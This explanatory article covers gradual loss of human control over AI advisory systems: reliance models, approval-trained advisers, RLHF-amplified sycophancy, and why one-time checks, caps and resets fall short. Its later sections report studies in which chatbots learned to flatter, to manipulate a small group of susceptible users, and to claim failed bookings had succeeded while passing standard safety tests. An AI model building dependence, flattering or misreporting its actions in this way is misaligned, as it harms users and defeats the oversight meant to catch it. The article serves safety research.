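# Gradual loss of control over AI advisory systems

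## What is an AI adviser, and what would losing control of it mean?

An AI adviser, or advisory system, is an AI system that produces a recommendation, score or draft for a person to judge before anyone acts on it. Hospitals use advisers to rank patients by urgency, banks use them to score loan applicants, and a chatbot becomes one when someone asks it whether to take a job. Many people could use AI for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

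Having an AI propose and a person decide is appealing because a bad proposal does no harm unless somebody acts on it. Control is gradually lost when people still formally make the decisions, but in practice the adviser comes to determine outcomes they had reserved for themselves. This happens over months or years, and no single step looks like a handover of power.

### Advisers and agents

The opposite of an adviser is an AI agent, which Bengio and colleagues define as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An email agent, for example, sends a message itself instead of leaving a draft for the user, as an adviser would. Many of the products companies sell as "assistants" are agents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes even an assistant that does only secretarial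 work as having significant autonomy to plan and execute tasks in its domain. A single product can also switch from adviser to agent within a minute, by suggesting a restaurant and then booking the table.

Engineers who automated cockpits and control rooms met this blurred line long before chatbots. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a ten-level scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), based on a list that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it presents all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer takes it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked,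 and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are clearly advice. Level 5 is a borderline case because the machine can carry out the action itself, but the definition above still covers it because the machine acts only after a person approves. Level 6 falls outside the definition because the machine acts unless someone objects, even if the person is busy or absent.

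The same model splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and this matters more for advisers than the ladder does. A system that only lists options for a doctor sits low on the scale for decisions. If it has also chosen which test results the doctor sees, it sits high on the scale for information and has shaped the decision before recommending anything. Critics also object that the ladder's single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design might increase both automation and control.

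### Who decides, and what settles the outcome

The levels describe what a design permits but not how people use it, and changes in use can give an adviser more influence without anyone redesigning it.

A hypothetical hospital installs an AI adviser for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The software reads each patient's vital signs and the nurse's note, then proposes a category from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). A doctor can change the category and must sign it before it takes effect. After two years, the doctor has signed every proposed category without changing any.

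Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules, and the doctor holds all of it. Effective influence is how much the outcome depends on the system's output, regardless of who formally decides. One can test for it by asking whether this patient would have waited longer if the software had proposed a 4 instead of a 2. If the answer is yes for nearly every patient, the software is determining the order of treatment and the doctor is only approving it.

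Nobody can answer that question from the records alone. The acceptance rate, meaning the share of recommendations that users adopt unchanged, is 100 per cent here, which could describe either of two departments. In one, the doctor examines each patient, forms a view and finds that the software agrees. In the other, the doctor clicks to accept without forming a view. Reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice without independent judgement, is close to zero in the first department and close to total in the second. One way to tell them apart is to seed an error, which means inserting a wrong recommendation on purpose and watching whether the doctor catches it. A doctor who just clicks may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, or may simply be short of time, with forty people waiting in the corridor.

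Rules about oversight mostly concern formal authority. Bengio and colleagues define a "human in the loop" as an approach in which humans keep decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them, and both doctors formally meet that definition. But their job has changed. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." A doctor who used to judge patients now judges recommendations about patients, which is a different and possibly duller task.

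Effective influence also comes in degrees. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a mathematical treatment of advice, puts it on a scale from 0, a system with no influence on behaviour, to 1, an agent acting through the human. The clicking doctor is near 1, so the level 5 system the hospital bought behaves much more like a level 7.

### What can change after deployment

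If somebody has tested an AI adviser, we know how it behaves on its first day of use. Adaptation is any change in the system after that day, and it takes several forms.

Retraining on feedback is the most familiar way an advisory system changes. The supplier of the triage software collects the categories that doctors accepted or corrected and trains the next version on them. If each version starts from the previous one, a practice that Bengio and colleagues list as continual fine-tuning, a small shift in one round carries over into the next. A system with memory stores notes from earlier cases and consults them in later ones, while the model itself stays the same. Personalisation fits the output to one user, so a cautious doctor and a brisk one on the same shift end up with slightly different advisers. Some systems can also write tools or standing instructions for their own later use. For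 example, a script that the system wrote on a busy night to filter out "duplicate" symptoms may still be running after everyone has forgotten about it.

Retraining an AI adviser usually produces a new version number, which can prompt a hospital to test it. Memory, personalisation and tools the adviser writes for itself can also change what a user sees, but without a new release to prompt testing.

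However, the system is only one of four things that can change, and people will struggle to fix a loss of control if they don't know which one changed.

| What changes | In the triage department | What can stay exactly as it was |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A retrained version gives young patients with chest pain a less urgent category | The doctors, the protocol, the patients |
| Its users | Doctors read the recommendation first and the chart rarely | The software, to the last line |
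| The organisation's rules | Managers cut review time from five minutes to one, or start allocating beds by the same score | The software and the doctors' skill |
| The data | The district ages and sicker patients arrive, or the records fill up with categories that the adviser itself proposed | The software and the protocol |

Restoring last year's version of the software would reverse only the change in the first row. The changes also affect one another. If doctors accept more of the system's advice, and the supplier trains the system on what they accept, the change in the users changes the data and then the system. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs.

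Drift is the cumulative effect of small changes that move an AI adviser away from the purpose or limits people set at deployment. Comparing this month with last month tends to miss drift because each change is small. People can detect it by comparing every later version or measurement with a frozen baseline, which is a fixed early version or measurement.

### Losing control, suddenly or slowly

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Their glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. By these definitions, a hospital has not lost control of an adviser that gives terrible advice if it can readily stop using it.

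For a single adviser in a single organisation, a somewhat lower bar is more useful, under which control is lost when people can no longer correct, limit or withdraw the system without unacceptable expense or disruption. People will disagree about what is acceptable. A hospital that could remove its triage software only by closing the emergency department for a month has, on most views, lost control of it, even though removal is possible.

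The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished two kinds of loss of control. In the "active" kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the "passive" kind, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. The report said researchers had focused most on active, unintended scenarios. The 2026 edition covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control and leaves the passive kind to a footnote and a glossary entry, which describe it as over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions of society.

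Active and passive loss of control have very different requirements. For active loss, Bengio and colleagues list three factors: a system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include deception, long-range planning and evading oversight. The system in the example of the clicking doctor needs none of these, because passive loss can happen even with a fairly unsophisticated system if it is right often enough that people stop checking its advice.

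Losses of control also differ in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which sorts the literature using accident-analysis methods that treat safety as a problem of control, distinguishes "decisive" losses from "accumulative" ones that could take years, such as the society-wide gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and co-authors describe. When a loss is sudden, as when an agent disables its monitor, investigators can date it and look for what changed just before. A gradual loss may have no such date, because the system becomes harder to do without over time. In the first year, the triage department could easily switch its adviser off. Later, the experienced triage nurses have moved on and their successors have never sorted a waiting room unaided. This is deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do the task without the system.

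Slow loss of control is often passive too, but either can happen without the other. A ministry could hand a whole class of decisions to a machine overnight, with everyone's consent, and a system with bad aims could pursue those aims slowly.

### No plot required

People can lose control of an AI adviser without a scheming machine or a negligent doctor being to blame. Oberman gives the everyday example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. The driver's goals have not changed, but the driver has developed a habit of not overruling the assistant. Each step towards that habit was sensible, because checking a source that is nearly always right is mostly wasted effort.

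Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion by a different method. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a diagram of who controls what to identify how each potentially unsafe control action might come about. This produced about 250 scenarios, which were reduced to about 30 types. In one type, over-trust, the controller becomes too confident because of the system's past performance and stops scrutinising its outputs. The good performance that everyone wants from the system is therefore what causes the failure. The scenarios are hypothetical, and a large language model helped to generate and group them, so they show that failure can happen this way but not how often it does.

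None of this rules out hostile intent or badly chosen goals, and either would make matters worse. They are just not necessary.

### When more reliance is fine

People don't recompute a calculator's square roots, but they haven't lost control of calculators. The answers are good, anyone can check one by squaring it, and exam boards have openly decided which papers allow calculators. An AI adviser can meet the same three conditions if its advice is good, its users remain able to judge that advice, and its role expands only by explicit decision.

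The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, also states that an organisation should hand decisions to an AI application deliberately, specify what it is handing over and, as a rule, not do so in secret. Suppose the triage department compares the software's categories with those of a panel of senior doctors for six months and finds close agreement. The medical director then signs a protocol under which categories 4 and 5 take effect unless a nurse objects, and doctors keep sorting some patients unaided. Reliance and effective influence have both increased, but control is intact because the director knows what the hospital gave away and can take it back. If the same practice had developed because the evenings were busy, the waiting room might look the same, but nobody would have decided on the practice or be monitoring it.

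The condition about judgement is hard to meet because people often buy an adviser that is better than they are at something, and they may then be unable to check each answer on its merits. They can still check outcomes, review a sample of answers more slowly or ask for an independent second opinion. Whether this counts as judging the advice or only as trusting it in a more organised way probably depends on how soon mistakes show up, which might be within hours for a sorting tool but after a decade for a strategic adviser.

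### The oracle in the box

The hope that a system is safe if it can only talk is older than today's chatbots. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle, a name that LessWrong's community reference page *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, considered an oracle that acts in the world only by answering questions. They had in mind a superintelligence, with great power to direct the future according to possibly flawed goals. The idea was to restrict its interface because nobody knew how to guarantee that its goals were sound. The paper found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

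Later designs restricted the oracle further. In one, the oracle would choose its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it, so it would have no reason to manipulate the reader. In another, it could transmit only a small amount of information, which leaves less room for manipulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different objection in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. An oracle might not weigh the consequences of its answers, or might not care about them as the questioner would, and so might give no warning. People would then wield powers that they could not have invented and would have to foresee the results themselves.

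Even a boxed oracle can affect the world if people believe it, because the person who reads its answers and acts on them is part of the system. Oberman argues that the usual reassurance, that people are always free to ignore advice, applies to a single exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a whole relationship, during which the share of advice a person follows can change. The advisers now in use are also very different from a boxed oracle, since many remember their users and some learn from them.

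## How can a system that only gives advice gain control?

An AI system that only gives advice can gain control if each message makes people more willing to follow the next. In August 2026, Oberman built a small mathematical model of this process and used it to test the safeguards people usually propose for such systems. The work is a single preprint, and nobody has fitted the model to real users. But its assumptions are all explicit, so readers can change them and see which conclusions still hold.

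### How reliance grows

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message and the person acts. The person does what the message recommends with probability e, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. So e measures reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.1, the person follows the adviser without further thought in one round out of ten on average.

After each round, e changes:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

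The letter d stands for decay, the share of existing reliance that fades in a round, as when a driver who goes a month without satellite navigation starts noticing road signs again. h measures how strongly a message builds dependence. A flattering or very engaging message has a high h, and a plain answer may have an h of zero. The last factor, 1 − e, is how much further reliance can grow, which is very little for someone who already follows nearly all the advice.

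Suppose h is 0.01 and nothing decays. A person who starts at zero moves to 0.01 after one such message and to about 0.26 after thirty. If the adviser keeps sending these messages, e gradually approaches 1. With some decay, e instead levels off at h/(h + d), where the gain and loss in each round are equal. If h and d are equal, that level is one half.

Only the users change here, though they want the same things throughout. The software can run the same code on the last day as on the first, so a hospital would gain no protection by freezing it.

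### Why approval favours building reliance

The adviser in the model earns approval from its user, which could be a rating after each reply. It can send either the most useful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that builds some. If a tenant asks how to answer a difficult landlord, the most useful answer might explain the two points that matter, so that the tenant can handle the next letter alone. The less useful one might supply a finished letter, some praise and an offer to handle all future correspondence.

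Approval in each round is the usefulness of the message plus a bonus of a × e. Oberman includes the bonus on the assumption that users who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher. A message that builds reliance therefore lowers approval by c in the current round but raises it a little in every later round. Oberman compares this investment to the way firms sell cheaply at first to customers who will later find it costly to switch.

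Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how much later rounds count. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each round counts relative to the one before. At 0.95, the next round counts for 95 per cent of this one, and the round after that for about 90 per cent. Oberman treats the discount factor as a stand-in for the length of the relationship, so it is low for a chatbot that forgets everything at the end of a session and high for an assistant that someone keeps for years.

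Building reliance pays once the discount factor exceeds

c / (ah + c(1 − d))

Below that threshold, the policy that earns the most approval is to give the most useful answer every time. Above it, if there is no decay, the policy that earns the most approval is to build reliance from the first message until it reaches a certain level, and give the most useful answer from then on. The same software with the same reward can therefore give the most useful answers throughout short sessions but begin long ones by making the user more dependent on it.

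### The example in numbers

Oberman's worked example uses a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95, with no decay. The first reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1, but it raises e from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. After discounting, the later rounds are equivalent to 19 full rounds, so the message adds 0.19 of approval, more than the 0.1 lost. With a discount factor of about 0.909, they would be equivalent to only ten, and the message would break even.

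Each further message raises e by less, because e has less room left to grow. When e reaches about 0.47, another such message would gain the adviser less than it gives up, so the adviser stops trying to raise e. Reaching that point from zero takes 64 messages. After that, the adviser gives the most useful answer every time, but e does not decay. An auditor who sampled its replies after the hundredth round would find nothing to criticise, although the user would be following nearly half of them without thinking.

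Early ratings would also mislead a tester. For its first eleven messages, this adviser scores lower than one that only gives the most useful answer, because the bonus from reliance has not yet made up for the ratings lost by giving less useful answers. A tester would pick the better adviser after ten exchanges but might pick the worse one after a much longer trial. Over the whole relationship, however, building reliance brings only about 6 per cent more discounted approval than never doing so, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce a strategy with such a small and delayed benefit.

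Now suppose that e resets to zero every 15 rounds. Sending a reliance-building message at the start of a session loses 0.1, and the 14 later rounds recover only 0.097 after discounting. In a 16-round session, the later rounds recover 0.102, so the best policy builds reliance when sessions last 16 rounds but never when they last 15.

The sharp edge between 15 and 16 comes from invented numbers. Other values in the same formulas, still at a discount factor of 0.95, give very different answers:

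| Change to the example | Discount factor above which building pays | Level of e at which building stops | Shortest session in which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.47 | 16 rounds |
| Cost halved to 0.05 | 0.833 | 0.74 | 7 rounds |
| h ten times larger, at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 3 rounds |
| Cost doubled to 0.2 | 0.952 | Never starts | None |
| Reliance fades by 5 per cent a round | 0.952 | Never starts | None |

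A fairly ordinary rate of forgetting is thus enough to remove the incentive to build reliance, while a more engaging style of message makes building reliance worthwhile almost at once. Nobody has measured where real products fall in this range. Building reliance may also carry no penalty, or even be rewarded. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of the chatbot Claude gave potentially disempowering exchanges a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. If there is no penalty, building reliance is worthwhile in any session longer than a single round, and short sessions are no longer a safeguard.

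### Why a check at deployment is not enough

Suppose a hospital tests an adviser before launch, finds that doctors mostly ignore it and certifies that its influence is close to zero. It also sets a rule that no single message may shift a doctor's behaviour by more than e, the current share of rounds in which the doctor follows the advice. Oberman proves that every possible message passes this test, because a message can affect behaviour only in the rounds when the doctor follows it. The limit holds by algebra, so every message would still pass even as e rose.

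The launch-day certificate doesn't limit the eventual loss either. The loss can exceed any level short of total if the relationship lasts long enough, even if e began at zero. In the worked example, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the stopping point from 0.47 to about 0.90. Without knowing how long people will use an adviser, one can't tell from its influence at launch which of these to expect.

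Reading individual messages more closely would not solve this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do. For example, "Good plan, and check with me before you reply to her" leaves today's plan unchanged but encourages the person to consult the system again. Requiring a person to approve each recommendation has a similar weakness in the model, because growing reliance makes the person more likely to approve.

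However, the result applies only to a single check, with a limit on each message that rises with e. A hospital that measured reliance every quarter and compared it with a frozen baseline would see the increase. Oberman excludes such repeated checks from the paper, so the theorem is no reason to avoid them and, if anything, is a reason to use them.

### What caps and resets protect

Oberman divides a person's loss into two parts. The first, which Oberman calls the channel term, is how much less the person can now be sure of achieving from their current position, whatever the adviser says. The second, displacement, is any harm already done by leaving the person in a worse position than the one they started in. The usual safeguards affect these two parts very differently.

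A cap is a fixed limit on e that the conversation cannot raise. In the triage department, managers could require doctors to sort every fifth patient without seeing the software's category. The software could then influence at most 80 per cent of cases, however much the doctors came to trust it.

A cap limits the channel term. In the worked example, the guarantee lost per round is exactly e, so under a cap of 0.2 the person can still be sure of acting on their own choice in 80 per cent of rounds. The general result is much weaker, because in most settings one bad step can spoil many later rounds. The loss is then at most the cap divided by (1 − discount factor) squared. At a discount factor of 0.95, a cap of 0.05 gives a limit of 20, which is already the largest possible loss. A cap of 0.05 or higher therefore guarantees nothing in general, though it may still help in a particular case. A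 cap also doesn't remove the incentive to build reliance if it allows at least one reliance-building message.

A reset returns e to a starting level after a set number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, this removes the incentive to build reliance, because the relationship ends before the benefit to the adviser outweighs what it gave up early on. A reset doesn't put a firm limit on how far e can rise within a session. In 15 rounds, an adviser that built reliance for a reason other than approval could raise e to about 0.13 with an h of 0.01, and to about 0.77 with an h of 0.1. Someone who already trusted the adviser would start at a higher level.

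Neither safeguard undoes displacement. A couple who sold their house on an adviser's recommendation don't get it back by ignoring the adviser afterwards. Oberman shows the problem with a model that has two states, a good one and a bad one that nobody can leave. The adviser always steers towards the bad state, and a cap holds e at a constant level. If that level is 0.05, the person has a 5 per cent chance of falling into the bad state each round. The chance that they are still in the good state is below one half after 14 rounds and about 1 per cent after 90, even though the cap never fails. With resets, the person still ends up in the bad state eventually, because the adviser can rebuild some influence in every session.

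This makes timing important. A cap or a reset that an organisation adds after three years limits only what happens from then on.

Another difficulty is that a reset in the model changes the person, because e describes how often the person follows advice, but engineers can wipe only the software's memory. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week randomised study with 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, but people who used a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with and supported their views, still felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. People who used a neutral chatbot also felt more understood over time, but to a smaller degree.

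Users felt more understood from session to session even though the software retained nothing, so something evidently carried over in the users. It may not have been reliance, because no other measure rose, including people's stated intention to act on the advice, which is closer to e. The study therefore weakens the assumption that clearing a chatbot's memory also resets its user, but it does not show that reliance builds up across resets.

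### Credit for good advice

A model that counted all influence as harm would classify a good doctor as harmful. Oberman avoids this by subtracting a credit when the adviser's actual behaviour leaves the person better off than the worst possible adviser would.

If an adviser always recommends what the person was going to do anyway, the person's results are as good as they would have been alone. At an e of 0.47, the person loses 0.47 of their guarantee per round, but the credit is also 0.47, so the net loss is zero. If the adviser's recommendations were better than what the person could have done alone, the net loss would be negative, which counts as a gain.

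Losing the guarantee still counts as a separate loss, because the person would be badly exposed if the adviser changed. Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee". The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly from Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used.

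This is a strict standard. By the same measure, anyone who follows an accountant's instructions without checking them has lost some control over their taxes. That is usually acceptable because the client can switch accountants. The person in the model can't switch advisers or decide to rely on this one less, because only the adviser's messages and the passage of time change e. The model shows how influence can build up to the point where being able to leave matters, but it assumes the person can't leave and doesn't explain how people lose that option.

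### Which assumptions carry the result

One assumption is that the system's behaviour reflects approval it will earn much later. A chatbot whose training rewards each reply separately has, in effect, a discount factor of zero. By Oberman's theorem, its best policy is then to give the most useful answer, no matter how long people use it. Adding memory to a product doesn't change this by itself. The incentive appears if training also rewards what happens later, such as whether users return next month. A developer could therefore learn a lot about the risk by checking what period the reward covers.

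The harm in the worked example also comes from an assumption. Each round, the person chooses between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but both of the adviser's main messages are assumed to push them towards the easy one. The approval reward does not explain this, since a message endorsing the hard task would earn as much approval as the most useful answer. So the theorem shows why influence might accumulate under an approval reward, but not that the adviser would use it badly.

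In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions and let them discuss five of the questions with an adviser before answering again. Reliance on the AI advisers tended to be high in the first few conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This casts doubt on the worked example, in which reliance starts at zero and grows. If reliance in fact starts above 0.47, the adviser in the example has no reason to build it, but only because the adviser already has as much influence as it would have tried to gain.

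The same experiments also bear on the model's most obvious omission, the quality of the advice. In the model, e depends on how messages make people feel about the adviser and never on whether it is right, a choice Oberman defends as planning for the worst case. When Jones and colleagues told people the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that was always right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent and 48 per cent respectively. Leaving out quality is therefore fairly realistic for career advice but unrealistic for driving directions, where a wrong turn is soon obvious. However, the experiments covered only five conversations, so they can't show what happens over a year.

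The model also assumes a very passive reader, who either obeys a message or acts as if they had never seen it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead and then picks a third route. The model can't represent that driver, although competent professionals are supposed to use advice as information. It also simplifies reliance to a single number. The same person may follow every driving direction and ignore everything the assistant suggests about money, and an average would describe neither habit.

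Oberman's analysis omits two other losses that could make matters worse. First, an adviser might change what a person wants, so that they no longer miss what they gave up. Oberman measures loss against the person's original wants and leaves changes in those wants to future work. Second, people may lose the skill to act without the adviser, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore it.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a rival model based on skill. In this model, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, and their skill grows with practice and fades without it. The two processes reinforce each other, so people end up either skilled and independent or unskilled and fully dependent. Small differences at the start can decide which, and a better AI leads more people to become dependent. With the paper's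 default settings, someone exactly as skilled as the AI becomes independent if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and dependent if they begin by delegating more.

Nobody has calibrated this model either. But it assumes only that people respond sensibly to good results, not that the adviser is rewarded for approval or sends messages that build reliance. If this model is closer to the truth, using short sessions to remove the adviser's incentive would not address the main cause, and requiring people to do some of the work themselves would help more.

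Both models also describe one person using one system, whereas doctors in a triage department can see what their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it first. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made users more likely to do the same, an overreliance score rose from about 0.3 to 0.51. This is also a simulation, but it suggests that e can rise without any change in the advice. Such social influence is also a problem for caps, which work only if the process they limit doesn't affect them. Oberman points out that the people who set and enforce a cap are users themselves, and they may come to see less need for it.

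## What does training on users' approval do to advice?

An AI adviser trained on its users' approval learns to give answers they rate highly, which may not be the answers that help them. Oberman's model mostly leaves this problem out, because its users rate less useful answers lower unless they already rely on the adviser. Real people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what users believe or want to hear even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement.

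### How ratings become a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Its developers train it on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements of its own answers. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sharma and colleagues point out that developers now also use training data generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

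RLHF usually begins with people choosing between two answers to the same question. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will be evenly split between them, and when the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent will choose the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model stands in for the human raters, it passes on their biases along with their good judgement.

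*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training can also make those biases much stronger. Developers normally penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With that penalty, each answer's probability after ideal training is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

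Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into an adviser's usual behaviour. Suppose people ask for help with a savings plan that rests on a mistaken belief about tax. Before training, the model goes along with the mistake 30 per cent of the time and corrects it the other 70 per cent. Raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55 per cent of comparisons, so its score is about 0.2 higher. If β, the weight that training gives to the score, is 1, the trained model agrees 34 per cent of the time. It agrees 54 per cent of the time with a β of 5, and 76 per cent with a β of 10.

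The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it had done so only once in 1,000 times, the same training at a β of 10 would still leave it agreeing less than once in 100. A model that strongly favors the correct answer at the start is therefore fairly safe from this effect. Personal advice probably has less of this protection, because it often has no settled answer.

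The data cause the system to change in this process. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This would not remove any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

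### What people approve of in the moment

People usually rate an answer right after reading it, before acting on it. At that point they know whether it was pleasant and whether it saved them work, but often not whether it was right.

The evidence is strongest for flattery and agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among several chatbot styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

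Approval can favour certainty for a similar reason. Someone who asks whether an ex-partner still loves them can't check the answer, so "definitely, give it two weeks" may be more satisfying than "I can't tell from these messages". Approval can also favour systems that take over the decision, because a finished message is less work for the user than a question about what they want to achieve. Researchers have less direct evidence that ratings reward certainty or taking over decisions than that ratings reward agreement.

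More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and with no special instructions (the default). When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

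The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the four versions. In one study, 200 people discussed political topics with their version, and in another, 198 people asked theirs for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

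These results suggest that people rate an adviser lower when it disagrees with them, but might not rate it higher when it flatters them more than it already does. The default version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Training on these ratings might therefore keep an adviser at that level of sycophancy without steadily increasing it. The study compared instructions and didn't train any model, so it can't show whether this would happen.

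### Systems that gain by changing their users

An adviser trained on users' approval can also win more of it by changing the users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates this problem with a news recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what its readers like, or by making them more predictable. For example, it could feed them one topic until they care about little else, or drive away readers with unusual tastes. The developers wanted only better predictions, but the accuracy score rises in all of these cases.

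Rewarding the system only for its immediate results should remove its incentive to change people for later gain, but Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail. In one of their tests, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation, against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should have learned never to cooperate.

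A simple learning method behaved as intended. The researchers then trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the selection happened, so they survived. Programs trained with another common learning method kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection.

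In Oberman's model, training that rewards each reply separately gives an adviser no reason to build reliance. This result is less reassuring if a company trains on single replies but then chooses between finished versions by how much people use them. That choice could favour a version that builds reliance, even though no single reply was rewarded for doing so.

In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. By design, seeing an article always increased a simulated reader's interest in its topic, so the result shows that a change in training can speed up such drift, but not that real readers respond this way. The proposed fix was to move each program between separate copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of its actions would go to another program. This worked in the simple tests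 but not in the news service.

### The susceptible two per cent

Four years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for a similar problem in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

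The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel and other bookings, advice on whether to do something harmful, and political questions. In the first version, every simulated user could be won over by a bad answer, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. For instance, it learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave a thumbs-down when told of one.

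Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers changed the mix of users in the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent gave positive ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Notes about these users described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habit in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the notes didn't explicitly identify the gullible users.

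Average scores would hide this problem almost completely. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and a chatbot trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored no differently from the original chatbot. When they let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either.

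The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. It also raised the chatbot's test scores, making the chatbot look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

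Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiments and designed them to reward harmful answers. They call the setting with advice on harmful actions unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do with flawed ratings, but they don't measure how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues do point to a parallel study by Wen and others that used human raters. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were right.

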